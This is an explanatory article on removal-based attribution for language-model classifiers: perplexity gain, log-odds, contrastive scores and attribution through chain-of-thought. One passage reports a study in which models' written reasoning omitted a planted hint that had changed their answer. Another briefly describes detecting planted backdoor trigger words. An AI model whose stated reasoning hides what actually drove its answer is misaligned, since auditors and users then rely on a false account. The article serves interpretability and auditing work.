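# Perplexity-gain attribution: explaining a language model's label by removing phrases

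## How a language model labels a text, and what an explanation of the label should do

Perplexity-gain attribution explains why a language model gave a text a particular label. An analyst removes a phrase, runs the model again on the remaining text, and measures how much less probable the label has become. If the probability that an e-mail is labeled "spam" falls from nearly 100% to about 50% without the words "gift card", those words get a high score. "Perplexity gain" is a descriptive name, not a settled term. Researchers have published essentially the same measurement under the names leave-one-out error, prediction difference, information difference and erasure, and it has no single inventor.

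### Three ways to get a label from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each break into two pieces. The model uses those eight tokens to compute, for every entry in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5), the probability that it comes next. The most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. To produce a whole reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

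A language model is already a kind of classifier, with its whole vocabulary as the classes. To sort e-mails or insurance claims with it, a developer has to reduce these 200,000 classes to a few.

One way to label texts with a language model is to take a model already trained on large amounts of text, add an output layer that computes one score per class, and train the result on labelled examples. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the weights fix both the number of classes and their meaning. A bank that wants to add "chargeback" to its list therefore has to train the model again. This limitation may not matter for a narrow and stable task, and Raschka (2026), in *Language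 Models for Text Classification*, doubts that the newer general-purpose systems beat a specialised classifier on such tasks in accuracy, speed or cost.

Prompting needs no new layer. The developer writes an instruction, pastes in the text, lists the permitted labels, and reads off the probability of each label as the continuation. A label of several tokens, w₁ to wₘ, gets the product of their probabilities, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

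P(label) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₘ | prompt, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

If no label is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most one. The remainder is the total probability of all other replies the model could have given, such as "I think this is". Many developers discard the remainder and apply a softmax to the labels alone. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that ordinary open models, read in this way and without further training, perform about as well as a commercial system built for the purpose. A known weakness is that the probabilities shift with the wording of the labels and the order in which the prompt lists them. For example, "fraud" and "fraudulent" can get different probabilities for the same message. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) tries to correct both biases.

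The commercial system in that comparison is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. It belongs to a new class called typed decision models. The caller sends a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. It cannot write text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), compares it to a function call that takes in unstructured data and returns a decision and its probability. Larger companies followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability of a similar service in October, and *The Gemini Decisions API Scores Options Instead of Writing Text* (2026) describes Google's version from November.

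Because the caller can change the options with every request, a typed decision model cannot have one output per class. Brom and Weigang describe how Laya, a model with openly available weights, scores changing options. Laya places a marker token in front of each option and processes the question, the options and the text together. A small network, shared by all options, converts the model's internal vector at each marker into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early research, notes that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so it is unknown whether Jev works similarly.

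In all these arrangements, once a softmax is applied over the labels, a label's probability depends on the competing labels as well as on the text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that three decision models, choosing among passages of which more than one was correct, each gave one correct passage a probability over 0.90 and another correct passage under 0.10. An explanation based on changes in a label's probability therefore has to allow for two reasons it might fall: the evidence for the label weakened, or a rival label gained.

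### Log-probability, surprisal and perplexity

The probability of a long sequence is a product of many probabilities and quickly becomes tiny, so software usually adds their logarithms instead. The log-probability of a label is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is zero when the label has probability 1 and negative otherwise. In the Krusty Krab example, "No" had a log-probability of −1.018, so its probability was *e* to the power of −1.018, or about 0.36.

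Surprisal is the negative log probability, usually with logarithms to base 2, which makes the unit the bit. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Perplexity undoes the logarithm, so for a one-token label it is 1 divided by the probability. It can be read as a number of equally likely alternatives. A label with a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4, the same as one face of a fair four-sided die.

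| Label probability | Log-probability | Surprisal (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 6.64 | 100 |

For a label of several tokens, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

Suppose the two tokens of "billing dispute" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 0.0625, and its square root is 0.25, so the perplexity is again 4. The averaging keeps long labels from looking improbable just because they are long, but it also means that two labels can have the same perplexity when one is four times as probable as the other, as here.

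This computation requires the model's probabilities, which not every vendor supplies. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude returned no log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the few most likely tokens. Typed decision models always return probabilities, but one of them, Jev, rounds them to two decimals. Brom and Weigang found that on 71% to 79% of their test items, depending on version and language, Jev gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.995, which is returned as 1.00. A perplexity computed from 1.00 is exactly 1, whatever the unrounded probability was.

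### Attribution and the highlighted text

Older text classifiers were easier to explain than language models. According to Raschka, the usual way to build a spam filter about fifteen years ago was to count how often each word occurs in a message, then use logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to learn a weight for every word. Anyone could look up which words pushed a message towards "spam". This method ignored word order, so it treated "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" as identical. Language models take order and context into account, but they contain no list of word weights to look up.

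Attribution tries to recover something like that list for one text at a time. It gives each word or phrase a number for how much it counted towards or against the label. The number is positive if the phrase made the label more probable than under some baseline, such as the same text without the phrase, and negative if it made the label less probable.

Take an invented message to which a classifier gives the label "fraud" with a probability of 0.92:

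> Hi Dana, lovely seeing you Sunday. I need the **gift card codes** *before noon*, will pay you back.

Bold type marks the strongest evidence for the label here and italics mark weaker evidence; most software uses darker and lighter shading and calls the result a heat map. The highlighting comes from numbers like these, also invented:

| Phrase removed | Probability of "fraud" without it | Fall in probability |
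|---|---|---|
| gift card codes | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| before noon | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| will pay you back | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| lovely seeing you Sunday | 0.95 | −0.03 |

Removing the friendly remark about Sunday makes the message look slightly more like fraud, so the remark has a negative score. The simplest score is the fall in the label's probability, and perplexity gain makes the same comparison on a different scale.

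### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most readers would find that highlighting convincing because gift cards are often used in fraud, which is a reason to be careful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. For a classifier, we can use a narrower definition, in which a faithful explanation shows what the label depended on.

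An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful, or the reverse. Suppose a second fraud classifier's training data came from a single gang, which opened every message with "Hi" and a first name. This classifier may label Dana's message as fraud because of the greeting, with the gift cards having almost no effect. A heat map with "gift card codes" in dark red would then be plausible but wrong. A faithful heat map would show "Hi Dana" in dark red, which would look like a software fault.

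Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme fictional case, in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users soon do better at their task because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, yet no highlight has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither users' approval nor an improvement in their work can establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out marking an explanation against the words human annotators would choose, since a good explanation of a mistaken label should expose the mistake. This objection is strong, but it leaves a gap, because people are the obvious judges of an explanation. Most of the tests researchers use instead involve removing more words.

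They also don't expect any method to pass every test. An explanation is far simpler than the model, so it must lose information, and a determined critic will find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of text. They also report, without endorsing it, the assumption behind heat maps that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This is rarely true of language. In "not good", for example, you can't state what either word contributes without considering the other.

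### Why an auditor needs the faithful kind

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and believes its explanation shows how the program actually reached its prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge a false reason to rely on the prediction.

An auditor of a content moderation system similarly wants to know whether the label "hate speech" depends on slurs or just on the mention of a religious group. If the explanation highlights the slurs when the label really depends on the group's name, she will approve a classifier that also removes harmless posts by the group's members. In a hospital, a model that sorts notes by urgency might rely on the letterhead of the intensive care unit, in which case it will misjudge urgent notes from elsewhere. A bank that freezes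 a customer's account because a fraud classifier flagged it owes the customer a reason, and if that reason is wrong, the customer will contest the wrong thing.

Companies often use the probability of a label as a safeguard. Box, which stores and processes business documents, uses OpenAI's service to route them and sends the less confident cases to human reviewers, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). This is a sensible way to catch errors, but the probability doesn't show which words the label depends on, as two of Brom and Weigang's test items show. Both are short requests in Portuguese that a version of Laya labelled with near certainty. The first asks for the time difference between California and New York, and its label, a time conversion, had a probability of 0.997. Almost all of that probability depended on the word "horária", which makes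 "diferença" mean a difference in time. The second asks for notifications about calendar events, and its label had a probability of 0.9999. Removing any single word from this request had no real effect, because several words each carried enough evidence for the label.

Part of a decision may not depend on the text. Brom and Weigang also ran Laya on an empty text, giving it only the five options. A version they had further trained on Portuguese requests chose the correct option 42% of the time, compared with 18% before that training. In about two thirds of cases, it picked the option that had been most common in the training data. Highlighting words cannot show this kind of preference, so an auditor should also run the model on an empty text.

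Four approaches give competing answers about when the change in a label's probability after a removal shows what the label depended on, and when it misleads. The simplest deletes the phrase and treats the change as a measure of how much the label depended on it. Critics object that deletion leaves broken sentences unlike anything the model was trained on, so they replace the phrase with other words. Both methods work poorly on the calendar request, where several words can stand in for one another, so a third approach removes words in many combinations and scores each word by its average effect. The fourth uses gradients, which measure how fast the label's score changes as the numbers that represent a word inside the model change slightly. It removes no words and needs far fewer runs of the model.

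## How the removal of a phrase is scored

Scoring a text takes one run of the model on the whole text and one more run for each phrase. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the full text and choose the label to explain, usually the most probable one.
2. Record that label's probability.
3. Delete one phrase, leaving the instruction and the list of permitted labels unchanged.
4. Run the model again and record the probability of the same label, even if a different label now comes out on top.
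5. Subtract one result from the other. The difference is the phrase's score.
6. Put the phrase back and repeat from step 3 with the next one.
7. Colour the text by score, with one colour for phrases that supported the label and another for phrases that counted against it.

Let x be the text, x∖s the text without phrase s, and y a label of m tokens. In this notation the label's perplexity is

PPL(y | x) = p(y | x)^(−1/m)

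and the perplexity gain of s is PPL(y | x∖s) − PPL(y | x). Taking logarithms before subtracting gives the log gain:

log gain = (1/m) × [log p(y | x) − log p(y | x∖s)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Both perplexities are calculated for the label, not the text itself.

Take the restaurant review "The food was cold, the waiter was rude, but the view was lovely". Suppose a model gives it the one-token label "negative" with a probability of 0.90. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

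| Clause removed | Probability of "negative" | Perplexity | Perplexity gain | Log gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 1.11 | – | – |
| The food was cold | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.069 |
| the waiter was rude | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 0.118 |
| but the view was lovely | 0.97 | 1.03 | −0.08 | −0.075 |

The phrase about the rude waiter gets the darkest colour, the one about the cold food a lighter shade of the same colour, and the one about the view the opposite colour. Neither complaint scores very high, partly because removing one leaves the other in the text. Some researchers therefore also remove phrases together.

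*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies the same subtraction to whole replies and calls it leave-one-out error, but does not divide by the number of tokens. Dividing by m does not change the ranking of phrases as long as the label stays the same. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) describes the subtraction as a prediction difference and cites a count of at least 25 attribution methods that delete or replace part of the input.

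Scoring a text of 40 phrases takes 41 runs, one on the full text and one for each deleted phrase. Liu and colleagues save about half of the computation, without changing the scores, by storing the first run's internal values and reusing those for everything before the deleted phrase. In most language models, these values stay the same because the model processes text from left to right. Reusing them doesn't work for a model like Laya, whose encoder lets every position also depend on the words after it.

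### The same fall on four scales

The comparison is older than language models. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed it for classifiers that work on tables of attributes, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. They estimated the prediction without an attribute by averaging over the values it could have taken, a forerunner of replacing words instead of deleting them. They gave three ways to express the change:

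- probability difference = p(y | x) − p(y | x∖s)
- information difference = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | x∖s)
- weight of evidence = log₂ odds(y | x) − log₂ odds(y | x∖s), where the odds are p / (1 − p)

For a one-token label, the log gain is the information difference in nats instead of bits. Weight of evidence is the fall in log-odds. The next table shows three falls in probability on these scales and on the raw perplexity scale, using natural logarithms.

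| Label probability falls | Probability difference | Perplexity gain | Log gain | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.9999 to 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| from 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.118 | 0.81 |
| from 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.693 | 0.70 |

Which of these three falls is the largest depends on the scale. The fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is the largest by probability difference, the fall from 0.02 to 0.01 by perplexity or log gain, and the fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 by log-odds.

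The choice of scale does not change the ranking of phrases within one text. All the removals start from the same label probability, and all four scores rise whenever the remaining probability falls, so every scale ranks the phrase about the rude waiter above the one about the cold food. The scale matters when an analyst compares phrases from different texts, or averages a word's scores over many texts to see what a classifier generally responds to. It also affects the colouring, since a phrase with twice the score of another phrase on one scale may have five times its score on another.

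Raw perplexity is a poor choice for averaging across texts. A drop in the label's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 gets 360 times the score of a drop from 0.90 to 0.80, so a few texts in which the label was improbable can dominate the average. With log perplexity, the ratio is about six.

The log gain has a weakness at the other end of the range, where the label is nearly certain, because it barely reflects changes that log-odds show clearly. If removing a phrase lowers the label's probability from 0.9999 to 0.99, the combined probability of all other outcomes rises a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. This wouldn't matter to a bank that reviews only decisions below 0.95, but it would matter to an auditor looking for the evidence behind a confident label. Log-odds seem the better scale for the auditor, provided she also prints the two probabilities, because a fall of 4.6 looks alarming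 without them.

Calculating log-odds, however, requires unrounded probabilities. Jev would round both 0.9999 and 0.996 to 1.00, hiding a fall of 3.7 in log-odds. Brom and Weigang found that Jev returned 1.00 both before and after 58% to 67% of the removals of words or spans, so there was no limit on how large the effect could have been. They could still be sure in 60% to 70% of decisions that removing some word or span lowered the log-odds, but they could identify the most important one in only 17% to 21%.

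Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative scale. They trained neural networks to rate the sentiment of film reviews, erased one word at a time, and divided the change in the correct label's surprisal by the surprisal before the erasure:

relative score = (surprisal without the word − surprisal with it) / surprisal with it

A positive score means the word helped. This follows the sign used in the paper's tables; the formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign. A word's overall score is the average of its scores in all the test sentences that contain it.

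In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" scored 104. Scores this high come from dividing by a surprisal close to zero. If the label has a probability of 0.99 with the word, its surprisal is only 0.01 nats, and the score reaches 104 if removing the word lowers the probability to 0.35. If the probability starts at 0.50, it would have to fall below 10⁻³¹ to give the same score. So a word's average score depends heavily on how confident the network was about the sentences containing it.

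This also makes models harder to compare. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate of the three networks, 32 in the next and 3.3 in the simplest. Li and colleagues conclude that the better networks are more sensitive to words that express sentiment. That may well be true, but a network that is more confident in its labels would also get higher scores for the same falls in probability, and the relative score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

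### Which label, and against which rival

An auditor who wants to know why a classifier gave a label should score that label, whether or not it is correct. Li and colleagues scored the correct label instead because they were looking for the causes of mistakes, and this works well for that purpose. Human annotators had marked "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" as negative. Erasing "revelatory" gave a score of −0.90, meaning that the surprisal of the correct label fell by 90%. The word "skip" had a similar effect in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a positive review. In both cases the network had presumably learned the word's usual sentiment but failed to account for how the sentence used it. Scoring the correct label requires a known answer, which a new e-mail doesn't have.

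With only two labels, the choice of which one to score still affects the size of a word's log gain, even though one label's probability rises by as much as the other's falls. If removing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.50, the word's log gain is 0.59 for "positive" and −1.61 for "negative", which rises from 0.10 to 0.50. In log-odds, the two scores are equal in size, at 2.2 and −2.2.

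Scoring a prompted language model also requires deciding whether to renormalise over the labels, because part of the model's probability goes to replies that aren't labels. In another invented example, a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.72, "positive" 0.08 and everything else 0.20. Deleting a phrase makes the model more likely to open with "This review is", and the probabilities become 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60. The raw log gain for "negative" is 0.69, a large effect. Renormalising over the two labels gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 both before and after the deletion, so the phrase scores zero.

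For one-token labels, the raw score is always the sum of two parts:

raw log gain = renormalised log gain + fall in the log of the labels' total probability

The second part is the same for every label. It measures how much the phrase affects whether the model answers with a label at all, which is worth knowing but isn't evidence for "negative". An analyst who wants evidence should renormalise the label probabilities and keep their original total as a separate check on each run. A typed decision model already returns renormalised probabilities.

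Another way to remove the shared part is to score a label against one rival. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why a model predicted one word instead of another, which they call the foil, and they answer the question with gradients as well as by erasing words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes out the erasure version, which is the change in the model's output for the target minus the change in its output for the foil. With log-probabilities as the output, this is

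contrastive gain = [log p(y | x) − log p(y | x∖s)] − [log p(f | x) − log p(f | x∖s)]

where f is the foil. Any factor common to both labels cancels, so renormalising makes no difference.

Contrastive scores can differ sharply from ordinary ones. For example, a model might give a customer's message probabilities of 0.60 for "refund", 0.30 for "complaint" and 0.10 for "question". Without the words "the lamp arrived broken", the probabilities are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The phrase has a log gain of 0.41 for "refund", but its contrastive gain against "complaint" is zero, since removing it cuts both probabilities by a third. The phrase explains why the model chose "refund" over "question", but not why it chose "refund" over "complaint". A customer who disputes being sent to the refunds team probably wants the second explanation.

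Brom and Weigang use the runner-up as the rival. They took 200 requests per language and swapped the three options that were neither the chosen label nor the runner-up. In about three quarters of the cases, this changed the decision or the runner-up, so the original comparison no longer applied. They warn against reusing a contrastive explanation for a different list of options, so a developer who edits the list has to compute it again.

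### The wording and length of the label

A label is a string of words, and a model may give more probability to a different string with the same meaning. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water, where "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list. A language model will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list, leaving less for "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 also picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picked "Canada" when "USA" was changed to "U.S. of A."

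For removal scores this competition can reverse the sign. Suppose the permitted labels are "fraud" and "other", and a customer's message contains the word "scam", which the model tends to repeat in its answer:

| Invented probabilities | "fraud" | "scam" | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full message | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Without the word "scam" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The log gain of the word "scam" for the label "fraud" is −0.34, so the heat map would mark the word as evidence against fraud. If the probabilities of the answers "fraud" and "scam" are added together, the word's log gain is 0.06, which is slight evidence for fraud. Renormalising over the permitted labels doesn't necessarily correct the negative score, because it shares the probability of "scam" among all the labels when it should all go to "fraud".

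Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that competing wordings can't change the predicted label if the probability left over for replies outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. This holds even if all of the leftover probability belongs to synonyms of the second label. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, so the leftover is 0.10, which is smaller than the gap of 0.20.

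The condition makes the prediction reliable, but not the removal score. With a leftover of 0.10, the true probability of the idea behind "whirlpool bath" is between 0.55 and 0.65. If deleting a phrase lowers the label's probability to 0.50 and the leftover stays the same, the range becomes 0.50 to 0.60, and the true value of the measured log gain of 0.10 could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.26. A small score is reliable only if the leftover is much smaller than the score.

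The easiest way to reduce the probability left for wordings other than the permitted labels is to list those labels in the prompt and add one or two worked examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, when models trained to follow instructions were given two examples, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of predictions on any of their three datasets. Some older models trained only to predict the next token, which few people would now use as classifiers, became less accurate when the prompt listed the options.

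Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction, which divides each label's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as the word "because" on its own. This often improves the choice of answer, but has no effect on the log gain of a phrase. The neutral prompt doesn't contain the text, so the divisor is the same with and without the phrase, and it cancels:

log [p(y | x) / p(y | neutral)] − log [p(y | x∖s) / p(y | neutral)] = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x∖s)

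The correction can still matter indirectly by changing which label is selected and therefore explained. It also stops cancelling if the analyst renormalises the corrected values over the labels, because each label then has a different weight in the total.

Label length causes a related distortion, and taking a mean per token, as perplexity does, doesn't fix it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that the mean overcorrects. When Llama 3.1 sorted questions by topic, it chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" too often if labels were scored by the product of their token probabilities, and "Business & Finance" too often if they were scored by the mean. "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &", which raises that label's average.

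Near-certain tokens also dilute removal scores. For example, deleting a phrase might halve the probability of "Business" and leave the two tokens after it at nearly 1. The whole label then loses half its probability, but its log gain is 0.23, a third of the 0.69 that a one-token label would get for the same loss. This doesn't matter when comparing phrases within one text and for one label, because their scores all have the same divisor. An analyst who compares phrases across labels of different lengths should drop the 1/m factor and use the total log-probability.

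Scoring only the first token of a label cannot distinguish labels that begin with the same token. "Very positive" and "very negative" do, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so every phrase would have the same score for both.

### How much to remove at once

The analyst in the restaurant example removed whole clauses, but could also have removed single words or, in a longer review, sentences and paragraphs. Brom and Weigang remove single words from requests of up to eight words and cut longer requests into eight spans of roughly equal length. Small units locate the evidence more precisely but break up expressions. For example, deleting "gift" from "gift card codes" leaves "card codes", which a fraud classifier may flag just as strongly. Large units keep expressions whole, but a paragraph's high score doesn't show which sentence produced it. Longer units also tend to score higher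 simply because they contain more text, so a heat map that mixes single words with long clauses is hard to read.

For long documents, Liu and colleagues first score whole paragraphs by deleting them. They keep the few with the highest scores, then delete sentences one at a time from a text made up of only those paragraphs. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on questions that a model answers from supplied documents. The approximation probably fails when two sentences in a paragraph make the same point, because deleting either one alone would give a score near zero, while deleting the whole paragraph would give a high score.

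Leap's open-source tool PIZZA uses a similar search with overlapping chunks, and splits only the chunks whose score exceeds a threshold. In Leap's demonstration, GPT-3.5 is given a story in which Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and John then enters the room. The model is asked to say in one word what John thinks is in the box, and it answers incorrectly. Nine consecutive tokens, from "box is labelled" through "John", have exactly the same score, 0.09. They probably belong to a chunk that the tool never split. If so, the heat map doesn't show any differences between them. Readers of a heat map therefore need to know the unit of removal.

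The demonstration also shows why it is useful to remove parts of the instruction, which the procedure above holds fixed. The word "word" in "Answer in 1 word" scored 0.31, among the highest scores and far above the label on the box. Leap changed that instruction and got a better answer. Someone auditing a classifier could run a separate round of removals that holds the text fixed and removes parts of the instruction.

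Deleting characters can also change the tokens next to the gap, and the analyst has to decide how to handle a stray comma or a lost capital letter. With closed models, it is even harder for the analyst to know what they have removed. PIZZA uses the tokeniser of the much older GPT-2 as a stand-in, which Leap admits isn't ideal. Removing whole words mostly avoids the problem.

### Models that reason before they answer

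Everything so far assumes that the label comes straight after the text. Many language models write out some reasoning first, and then the probability of the label given the text, p(y | x), is no longer something that one run can supply. The model samples a piece of reasoning c from the text, then produces the label from the text and the reasoning together. So

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

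where the sum covers every piece of reasoning the model could have written. A single run gives only p(y | x, c) for the one that happened to come up. When the analyst deletes a phrase, the model writes different reasoning, and the two label probabilities no longer differ only by the phrase.

One solution is to keep the model's original reasoning word for word when part of the input is deleted. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) do this and then compute the original answer's mean log-probability per token. This is the log gain again, and the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

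The reasoning often repeats the evidence. If it contains the sentence "The sender asks for gift card codes, so this is fraud", deleting "gift card codes" from the message will hardly lower the probability of "fraud", even though the phrase prompted the sentence. To address this, Wei and colleagues also delete each step of the reasoning in turn and score every later step, as well as the answer. An analyst can then trace the influence of a phrase to a step and from there to the label. One run scores all the later steps, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pieces deleted. Wei and colleagues tested the method on problems in mathematics, science and logic, where the steps build on one another. Whether it works as well for labelling e-mails is an open question.

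Holding the reasoning fixed also raises the question of which reasoning to hold. Here are invented probabilities of "fraud" for the four possible combinations:

| | Reasoning written with the phrase in view | Reasoning written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the message | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Phrase deleted | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Deleting the phrase reduces support for the label by 0.02 with the original reasoning and by 0.40 with the other reasoning. Swapping the reasoning while leaving the message intact reduces it by 0.28, and changing both reduces it by 0.68. The direct effect of 0.02 and the effect of 0.28 through the reasoning add up to 0.30 rather than 0.68, so no single number should be treated as the phrase's score.

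Causal mediation analysis separates a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate step. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied it to written reasoning in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, adding a phrase instead of removing one. In one version, a sentence at the start of a multiple-choice question claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, right or wrong, that the model hadn't chosen. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases across their models, datasets and types of hint. Even so, part of the hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. Searching the reasoning for a phrase therefore doesn't show an auditor whether the phrase acted through the reasoning.

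The alternative is to have the model reason again several times after each removal and count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this with parts of a prompt. In one example, a model has to work out how long a job on a puzzle will take, convert the units, and then give a smaller number than it calculated. It answered 1 all five times, ignoring the last instruction. Removing the request to convert units changed all five answers, four of them to 60, while removing the instruction to give a smaller number changed none.

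Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one answer in five. Without those figures the model had nothing to calculate, so it fell back on small round numbers, usually 1, which happened to be the original answer. The low rate of change therefore doesn't mean that the figures were unimportant to the calculation. The same problem can arise with a classifier that returns a default label when the evidence is missing.

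Counting changed answers is also less sensitive than measuring a change in probability, because it misses every effect too small to change the answer. With only five samples, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if none of the five changes. More samples narrow the range, but the model must generate new reasoning for each sample and each phrase removed. An analyst can avoid these problems by asking for the label with no reasoning. The scores are then well defined, but if the product lets the model reason first, they explain a different decision from the one its users see.

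## Perplexity of the label and perplexity of the text

So far, perplexity has meant the perplexity of the label, given the text. Most researchers use the word for the perplexity of the text itself. For a text x of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

This is the formula for a label of several tokens, applied to the text instead. A low value means each word was fairly easy to predict from the words before it.

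Removing a word can change either perplexity without changing the other much. Suppose a model labels a hotel review "negative" (all numbers invented):

| Word removed | Remaining text | Text perplexity | Probability of "negative" | Label perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | I would not recommend this hotel to anyone. | 20 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| this | I would not recommend hotel to anyone. | 55 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
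| not | I would recommend this hotel to anyone. | 18 | 0.04 | 25 |

Deleting "this" breaks the grammar but hardly affects the label, while deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite label. An analyst who scored words by how much deleting them raises the text's perplexity would highlight "this" and miss "not".

Text perplexity is also only a rough measure of fluency. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends it as a supporting check at most, because a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities of several generated passages. A passage made up of repetitions had one of the lowest, and a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

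A text's perplexity can have little to do with the perplexity of its label, even when it would be a good clue to that label. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), a model had to judge which of two texts it had written. Its own texts had much lower perplexity than texts by people or by unrelated models, but a text's perplexity had little to do with the probability the model gave to having written it.

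Some methods remove words and measure text perplexity for a different purpose. ONION, which *MSDT* (2022) describes, looks for trigger words that an attacker planted to make a classifier give a particular label. It scores a word by the text's perplexity with the word minus its perplexity without it, so a word scores high if the text is more predictable without it. This is a sensible way to find words that don't belong, but a harmless typing error can also score high, and the calculation doesn't use the label.

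### Comparing the same words before and after a removal

Comparing a text's perplexity before and after a removal is harder than it looks, because the two averages cover different words. The phrase's own tokens disappear from the second average. In a model that reads from left to right, the tokens before the phrase keep exactly the same probabilities, so the removal can affect only the tokens after it. The change in the text's log-probability therefore has two parts:

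log p(x) − log p(x∖s) = log p(s | before) + [log p(after | before, s) − log p(after | before)]

The first term is the log-probability of the phrase itself. The term in square brackets is the change in the log-probability of the rest of the text when the phrase is included.

Take the sentence "My aunt borrowed a theodolite and measured the angles". A theodolite is a surveyor's instrument, so the word is rare, but it makes the last three words much easier to predict. The table treats each word as one token and gives invented surprisals in nats:

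| Words | Number of words | Surprisal in the full sentence | Surprisal after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| My aunt | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| borrowed a theodolite and | 4 | 22 | – |
| measured the angles | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Whole text | 9, then 5 | 35 | 19 |

Removing the phrase raises the perplexity of the last three words from 7.4 to 55. The perplexity of the whole text falls from 49 to 45, but this is misleading because the removal also took out one very improbable word. Comparing only the words after the phrase can't measure the effect of a phrase at the very end of a text, which must score zero because no words follow it.

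Label perplexity avoids these problems when the label follows the text, because it is calculated only over the label's tokens, and removing a phrase from the text deletes none of them.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, gets the same advantage for ordinary text by fixing in advance which words the model has to predict. He takes a 30-token passage from the middle of a document and measures its perplexity as he reveals more of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens. He then repeats the measurements with the revealed words in random order and takes the difference, which isolates the benefit of word order. Across ten collections of writing and speech, this benefit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to distance, with an average exponent of 1.04, or 1.18 for log perplexity.

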